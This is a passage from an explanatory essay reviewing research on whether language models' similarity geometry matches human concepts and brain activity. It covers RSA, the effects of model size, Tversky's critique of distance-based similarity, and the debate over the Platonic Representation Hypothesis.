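| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.30 | 0.19 |

Bollepally and colleagues based both columns on the models' answers and didn't measure any activations. They call the second column the representational level and suggest that similar outputs may come from different underlying representations, but their data can't show a difference between a model's outputs and its representations.

The direct comparison is also easier to do well on. Suppose people and a model rate three sentences on just two questions, how ordinary each sentence is and how loud it is. People give (9, 1), (9, 2) and (7, 1), while the model gives (9, 1), (7, 1) and (9, 2), mixing up the last two. The ratings have a correlation of 0.93, because both sets are high for ordinariness and low for loudness. The correlation between the distances is −0.16. Distances remove whatever all the sentences have in common, so comparing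 them shows whether the model tells the sentences apart the way people do.

The direct comparison also averaged the ratings over all sentences of a type, which cancels out a lot of noise, while the distances came from single sentences. Even two groups of people would therefore agree less on distances than on averages. The researchers split their participants into two random halves and report correlations of 0.75–0.85 between the halves' distances, although they also give a range of 0.95–1.00 for the first prompt. GPT-4's correlation of 0.64 is fairly close to the lower range and far from the higher one.

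### Brain recordings

Brain recordings let researchers test model spaces without asking people for judgements. Du and colleagues used RSA to compare their fitted spaces with brain scans of people looking at photographs. Both models' spaces corresponded to activity in areas that respond especially to faces, bodies and places. Xinhua (2025) described the correlation as strong. But because these areas specialise in particular categories, any space that separates living things from buildings and landscapes should match their activity to some extent.

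Correlations with brain activity are often very small. Ramidi and Scharp describe a study that recorded electrical activity from the scalps of people listening to stories and measured how similar the responses to different words were. These similarities had a correlation of 0.057 with vectors from fastText and 0.086 with vectors from ELMo, which depend on the surrounding sentence. We can't say whether 0.086 is poor without knowing the highest correlation that noise in the recordings allows. If two recordings of the same words had a correlation of 0.04, even a perfect model of the underlying activity would reach only about 0.2 (the square root of 0.04).

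*Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (Hong, Shao and Feng, 2026) studies meanings that pass from one person to another. The researchers recorded the magnetic fields produced by a speaker's brain as the speaker told eight stories in Mandarin, and later those produced by the brains of 22 people as they listened to the audio. Twenty other people and five models rated 766 words from the stories on ten dimensions, including space, time, emotion and animacy (how alive something is).

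The researchers first used the ratings to predict the speaker's brain activity over time, and then used this predicted activity to predict the listeners' activity. They counted only what the ratings explained beyond the sounds of the speech. As a control, they replaced the ratings with random numbers but kept the timing of the words.

Both the human and model ratings did better than random ones, and the models' ratings explained about as much as people's. They also predicted how much each listener had understood equally well. But the ten dimensions were related to each other differently in the models' ratings than in people's. The researchers looked at which pairs of brain regions each dimension helped to predict. They could distinguish the human pattern from every model's by combining information about place and timing. The models differed most from the human pattern on animacy, and their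 overlap with the human ratings was lowest for emotion.

Hong and colleagues suggest that emotion and animacy depend on bodily and social experience, which text conveys only partly. This explanation is plausible, but the study didn't test it against simpler ones. For example, people rated emotion on a scale from −6 to 6 and everything else from 1 to 7, and a model might use the unusual scale differently. As in the study of figurative language, the researchers used the models' answers rather than their activations.

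### Why the findings on size conflict

We might expect larger models to match people better, but the studies disagree.

| Study | What it compared with people | Result for larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Studdiford and colleagues | Choices of 77 models | Better match (r = 0.45), but no separate effect once other features were included |
| Hong and colleagues | Ratings by five models | Better match on most dimensions, but not on emotion |
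| Bollepally and colleagues | Ratings by three Gemma models | No consistent change |
| Shani and colleagues | Vectors from more than 40 models | A model with 340 million parameters matched or beat some 100 times larger |

Part of the conflict comes from what "size" means. Hong and colleagues ordered the GPT models by outside estimates of their size, from GPT-3.5 up to GPT-4.1, because OpenAI hasn't published the actual sizes. They describe this order as a stand-in for capability. The newer models were also trained differently, and any of these differences could explain the trend. Their main statistical tests used 110 data points, one for each pairing of listener and model, but these came from only five models.

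The three Gemma models have the same problem, because they come from three different generations. For emotional sentences, the match to people's distances fell from 0.70 in the smallest model to 0.31 in the largest, while for slang it rose from 0.43 in the middle model to 0.69 in the largest. These uneven changes probably reflect differences in training more than the number of parameters.

Studdiford and colleagues had enough models to consider several features at once. The width of a model's layers had a separate effect, but the number of parameters added little to a prediction that already included width, instruction tuning and the other features. Larger models could still do better, because widening the layers is one of the main ways to make a model larger, and holding width constant removes much of the effect that size could have.

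The task matters as well. To answer 35,000 questions about similarity, a model has to understand the question, which larger models tend to do better. Clustering a model's vectors doesn't require this, and in that test even the word vectors of the 2010s rivalled current models. Size may therefore improve a model's use of its representations of objects more than it changes the representations themselves. Differences in task also complicate the evidence on images. According to Xinhua's summary of Du and colleagues' results, multimodal models made choices more like people's. Studdiford and colleagues found that training on images made no difference on its own and predicted a slightly worse match once other features were included. However, the participants and multimodal models in the first study saw pictures, while the second study gave its models only words.

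To isolate the effect of size, researchers would have to train models that differ only in size, then compare both their choices and their activations with people's. Studdiford and colleagues propose the training step, using open models and varying one feature at a time.

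## What would a geometric match say about human and machine minds?

Models' judgements of similarity already match people's to some extent. Suppose a future model's table of similarities between objects were identical to the human one. To conclude that the model had the same concepts as people, we would have to assume that distances capture what matters about human concepts, that the match didn't come from the method of comparison, and that two systems share a concept whenever they relate it to other concepts in the same way.

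### Is human similarity a distance?

The psychologist Amos Tversky challenged the idea that human concepts are points in *Features of Similarity* (1977). The distance from a to b always equals the distance from b to a. Distances also obey the triangle inequality, which means that a detour can't be shorter than the direct route:

d(a, c) ≤ d(a, b) + d(b, c)

Human judgements of similarity can break both rules. People rated North Korea as more similar to China than China to North Korea. Jamaica seemed similar to Cuba because both are Caribbean islands, and Cuba seemed similar to the Soviet Union because both were communist. But Jamaica and the Soviet Union hardly seemed similar.

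The available options also affected people's answers. When Tversky asked which of Sweden, Poland and Hungary was most like Austria, 49% chose Sweden and 36% chose Hungary. When Norway replaced Poland, 14% chose Sweden and 60% chose Hungary. Hungary's share rose by 24 points, more than the 15% who had chosen Poland, so the new option seems to have changed how people compared the others.

Tversky proposed comparing sets of features instead:

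similarity of a to b = θ × (shared features) − α × (features only a has) − β × (features only b has)

Suppose people associate ten features with China and four with North Korea, including three they associate with both. If θ is 1, α is 0.5 and β is 0.1, the similarity of North Korea to China is 3 − 0.5 − 0.7 = 1.8, while the similarity of China to North Korea is 3 − 3.5 − 0.1 = −0.6.

Defenders of geometry have several replies. Carol Krumhansl suggested in 1978 that similarity also depends on how crowded the space is around each item:

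dissimilarity of a to b = d(a, b) + α × (density around a) + β × (density around b)

If α is larger than β, an item in a crowded area is less similar to an item in a sparse area than the sparse item is to the crowded one. Regions can also produce asymmetry. If we measure similarity by the share of one region that another covers, a large region may cover half of a small one, while the small one covers only a tenth of the large one.

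Another reply, which Robert Nosofsky developed in models of how people categorise things, gives each dimension k an attention weight:

d(a, b) = √(sum over k of w_k (a_k − b_k)²)

People might give more weight to location when comparing Jamaica with Cuba, and to politics when comparing Cuba with the Soviet Union. Each comparison then uses a different distance measure, so the triangle inequality doesn't have to hold across them. The available options could also change the weights. But unless we can predict the weights, this theory could fit almost any judgement.

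We can also replace distance with conditional probability. "Keg" readily brings "beer" to mind, but "beer" brings many other words to mind before "keg". In *Evaluating Vector-Space Models of Word Representation* (2017), Nematzadeh, Meylan and Griffiths compared word vectors with people's responses in word-association tests. The popular word2vec and GloVe vectors couldn't reproduce important patterns in the responses because distances and angles are too restrictive. A topic model, which estimates how probable one word is given another, roughly reproduced the asymmetries despite being trained on a fairly small collection of text.

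Language models can make asymmetrical comparisons. Their outputs are conditional probabilities, and an attention head applies different weights to the position that receives information and the position that supplies it. Tversky's objections therefore apply more to tables of distances than to what a model can compute. The usual tables of human similarity judgments also leave out the effects Tversky found. In the odd-one-out task, people choose a pair without indicating which object resembles which, and researchers average over many third objects. If a model matched such a table perfectly, we would learn nothing about asymmetry and little about context.

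### Do models converge on one geometry?

A geometric match between language models and people might be one case of a wider convergence. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks with different training data and objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when some learn from images and others from text.

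Huh and colleagues measured how closely vision and language models agree, using pairs of pictures and captions from Wikipedia. For each pair, they found the ten pictures nearest to its picture in a vision model and the ten captions nearest to its caption in a language model. If three of the ten pictures belong with three of the ten captions, the overlap is 0.3. Better language models had higher average overlap with vision models. The highest scores were only about 0.16, though chance would give about 0.01. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 indicates strong or weak agreement.

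They suggest that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, that larger models are better at finding the best representation, and that networks favour simple solutions. They also prove that convergence happens in an idealised world. Some models learn to tell pairs of observations that occur together from random pairs. In the ideal case, the dot product of two observations' vectors equals, up to a constant,

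log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

Suppose 1% of scenes contain a cup, 2% contain coffee and 0.4% contain both. The two occur together 20 times as often as they would by chance, and log 20 is about 3. If captions mention cups and coffee exactly when they appear in the pictures, a vision model and a language model will both learn the value 3. But if people mention a cup only when it doesn't contain coffee, the two models will learn different values. The proof requires each observation to correspond to exactly one event in the world, and Huh and colleagues acknowledge that pictures and text don't meet this condition, since a belief in free speech, for example, is hard to photograph.

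Hu and colleagues found that context also shifts concepts in some of the same ways across language models. They predicted how a prompt would shift a target word's activation in one model by averaging the shifts of other words in that model, giving more weight to words whose shifts in a second model resembled the target word's. The predictions were better than those from shuffled weights, even after the researchers subtracted the average shift. So models agree to some extent on which concepts respond similarly to context, which a table for a single context would not show.

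Models that scored higher on a test of general knowledge tended to be more similar to Qwen2.5-32B, the most capable of the models (r = 0.78). But the models weren't fully independent, since several came from the same Qwen family and the three Ministral models were smaller versions of another model in the study.

### How much do the measurements show?

Larger models can appear more similar for reasons that have nothing to do with what they represent. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identified two. Some measures give unrelated sets of vectors a higher score when the vectors have more dimensions. Researchers also usually report the best score over all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs. If 1% of pairs of unrelated layers score above 0.2 by chance, the best of 100 independent pairs will exceed 0.2 about 63% of the time.

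To correct for both, the researchers shuffled which caption went with which picture, recalculated the best score many times, and found the threshold that shuffled data exceeded only about 5% of the time. The corrected score is

(observed score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

or zero if the observed score is below the threshold. With an observed score of 0.5 and a threshold of 0.4, it is 0.17.

For centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares whole tables of dot products, the correction reduced the correlation between language ability and similarity to vision models from 0.86 to 0.45. When similarity was measured by shared nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models converge on which items are close to each other, but not on the overall geometry.

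But vision and language models may agree only roughly even about which items are neighbours. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) noted that in a collection of 1,024 picture-caption pairs, a picture's nearest neighbours may not be very similar to it. As the collection grew to as many as 15 million pairs, the overlap between the ten nearest pictures and the ten nearest captions fell from 0.135 to 0.008. With closer matches available, a vision model might find a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same make of car. The overlap stayed stable when the number of neighbours grew with the collection, so the models still agreed on broad categories.

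Some decline is expected because a larger collection makes this a stricter test, but pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still had overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62 on the larger collections. This is good evidence that pictures and text lead to different fine structure. Longer captions helped, but with little gain beyond 100–250 words.

You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, separated scale from exact distance. As a global counterpart to nearest neighbours, they used the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the items. More capable models shared more of these links, even after the correction for chance. The researchers then gave less credit for a shared link if the two models disagreed about its length:

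credit = e^(−|log(d₁/d₂)| / τ)

With τ = 0.1, a link that is 10% longer in one model than in the other gets a credit of 0.39. At this setting, the average score fell to 39% of its original value for neighbours and 35% for the tree. Stricter settings also weakened the trend with model size. You and colleagues concluded that models converge much more on which items are related than on the distances between them. Their results suggest that the distances typically differed by roughly 10–20%, which could still be a large difference if most of the distances in each space are similar.

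However, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, point out that the tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour. These links made up about 88% of those the models shared, so the tree provided little separate evidence about global structure. They also found that correcting for the choice of the best layers could remove a real trend in CKA. When they compared fixed layers instead, similarity still rose with language model size, so whether models converge on a global geometry remains open.

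Shi and colleagues argue that much of the dispute arises because researchers use tests of different strength. For example, if we replace every distance with its square, each item keeps the same nearest neighbours but CKA can fall. A failed match doesn't rule out shared concepts, because two versions of a model can make identical predictions while having different distances and nearest neighbours, as in the example of "river", "lake" and "piano".

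### World, text or method?

Even a genuine match doesn't show that models have found the structure of reality. Language models learn from overlapping collections of human text, which may be enough to explain why they resemble one another. Shared text can't fully explain a match between a language model and a vision model trained only on images, but that match is weaker.

Ramidi and Scharp accept that different systems share structure, but reject the Platonic explanation. The word "dragon" is close to words for serpents and monsters in both English and Portuguese, and pictures of dragons could show the same pattern, even though dragons don't exist. They argue that people experience things in certain patterns and reproduce those patterns in what they write, photograph and record. For example, ordinary cameras capture the light that human eyes can see, usually from a human's height. In their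 view, the world influences the shared structure only through human senses and interests.

Human choices can also influence the models themselves. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often try to build systems that think like people, which could make representations converge even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

The method of comparison might also create similarity, because many training methods arrange vectors in similar ways whatever the data. The shuffled comparisons help rule this out. They break only the link between pictures and captions and leave the overall arrangement of each space unchanged, so the method alone can't easily explain an overlap far above the shuffled level.

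It is harder to separate the structure of the world from the structure of human experience. Ramidi and Scharp suggest training models on images, sounds and text from a simulated world whose structure researchers know. Researchers could then change what one kind of data leaves out and see whether the models still converge. Comparisons with the brains or behaviour of other species could also help.

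### What similarity leaves open

Two systems can have the same pattern of relations without representing the same things. Suppose the seven days of the week are evenly spaced around a ring. If we move every label one place along, so that Monday becomes Tuesday, the table of distances doesn't change. When researchers compare two tables row by row, they have already decided which items correspond.

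Most sets of concepts are less regular, so they are easier to match by their relations alone. Ramidi and Scharp describe a study that matched images with words without any paired examples. The method was up to 100% accurate on a small test with ten categories, and a more scalable version reached 51% on another set of ten. But Koepke and colleagues caution that such results come from restricted settings and may not extend to realistic collections.

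Philosophers disagree about whether relations of this kind could give words meaning. Bender and Koller imagined an octopus that learns to imitate two people by listening to their messages on an underwater cable. They argued that it wouldn't understand instructions for building a coconut catapult, because it has no experience of coconuts or catapults. Ramidi and Scharp reply that an octopus with a camera could match the geometry of images to that of the messages, and so work out what "coconut" refers to. But the camera already connects some of the octopus's representations to things in the world. Matching could extend that connection to words, though it doesn't explain how a system without any such connection would acquire its first one.

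*The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) raises a related problem from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose an internal state usually occurs when an animal sees a dog, but sometimes occurs when it sees a horse in poor light. If the state represents whatever causes it, then it represents "dog or horse in poor light" and is never mistaken, whereas we would like to say that it represents dogs and is sometimes mistaken. Finding the same state in another system doesn't solve the problem, since both systems could respond to dogs and to horses in poor light.

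One answer is that a state's meaning depends on its function. Traditional versions of this view rely on evolution, which would exclude language models. Landau and Keren prefer Nicholas Shea's version, in which learning and feedback can also give a state a function. To find out what a state represents, we need to know how the rest of the system uses it and how that use contributes to success or failure. The experiment that changed a model's answer by swapping "spider" for "ant" is therefore more relevant than a table of similarities.

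The same geometry can also support different processes. GPT-2 has a circle for the days of the week but can't do calendar arithmetic, while Llama 3.1 8B has a circle for the months and does the arithmetic in another way. Even if people had a similar circle, we wouldn't know how they use it.

We also can't infer from a match how a system learned its concepts. Ramidi and Scharp describe a simulation in which a learner used the similarities among about 21 familiar concepts to match new words with pictures. It chose correctly between two matches about 80% of the time. It did better when it learned concepts in roughly the order that children do, so similarity could help children learn words. But people and models could end up with similar spaces after learning in very different ways. We could learn more by teaching both a new concept and comparing how their judgements about related concepts change.

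### Human concepts and alien ones

Some researchers think a geometric match is substantial evidence of shared concepts. The philosopher Anders Søgaard, whom Ramidi and Scharp quote, argues that words that occur together tend to refer to things we experience together. Text can therefore give a model some of the structure of our mental representations. Hu and colleagues cite an argument by Piantadosi and colleagues (2024) that human concepts are probably vectors too, because vectors can account for similarity, features and relations in a single format. If a concept consists mainly of its relations to other concepts, matching those relations is a large part of having the concept.

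Pierucci and colleagues emphasise that models may also use distinctions for which people have no concept. We might be able to locate such a distinction, change it and measure the effects without being able to say what it means. Convergence between models wouldn't make their distinctions any more human, because two models could share the same unfamiliar one.

Pierucci and colleagues support this with a mathematical argument. An idealised, infinite space has more possible properties than there are finite descriptions, so some properties have no description. But a real model stores numbers with limited precision, so it has a finite number of possible states. We could in principle describe any property of those states with a list, though the list might be far too long for anyone to understand. Pierucci and colleagues accept that only experiments can show whether models use distinctions beyond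 human concepts.

Koepke and colleagues make a more modest comparison with the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's idea that each species lives in its own perceptual world. A bat's world is full of echoes, for example, while a tick's consists largely of differences in temperature. Vision and language models also differ in how they organise details, although they agree on broad categories. People may still have concepts for all of those details.

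The usual comparisons between models and people can't show how alien a model is, because researchers choose the items. A model could match every human judgement about suits, cars and flamingos while using thousands of other distinctions that never affect those judgements. Researchers could look for these distinctions by starting with activation patterns that change a model's behaviour, including patterns nobody can name, and testing whether people can learn to recognise the inputs that produce them.
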